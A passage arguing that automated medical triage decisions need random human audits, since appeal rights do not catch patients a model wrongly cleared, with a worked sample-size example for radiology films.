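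Automated cases should still be monitored, even though the objection to nominal review is strong. Letting people appeal to a human, as Article 22 often requires, directs reviewers' time to cases where somebody has a reason to complain. This works for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about the refusal, but it doesn't help a patient whom the model wrongly cleared, who has no reason to appeal.

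Those patients depend on the random checks that the hospital already needs for tracking the radiologist's accuracy. A random 5% of the 750 films in the example would be about 38 films, and only two or three of those would come from untreated patients with fluid. At that rate, the hospital would have to process about 20,000 films to find 50 such patients, enough for only a rough error rate for the group. It could find them sooner by sampling only from films that show no tube and that the model has labelled clear.
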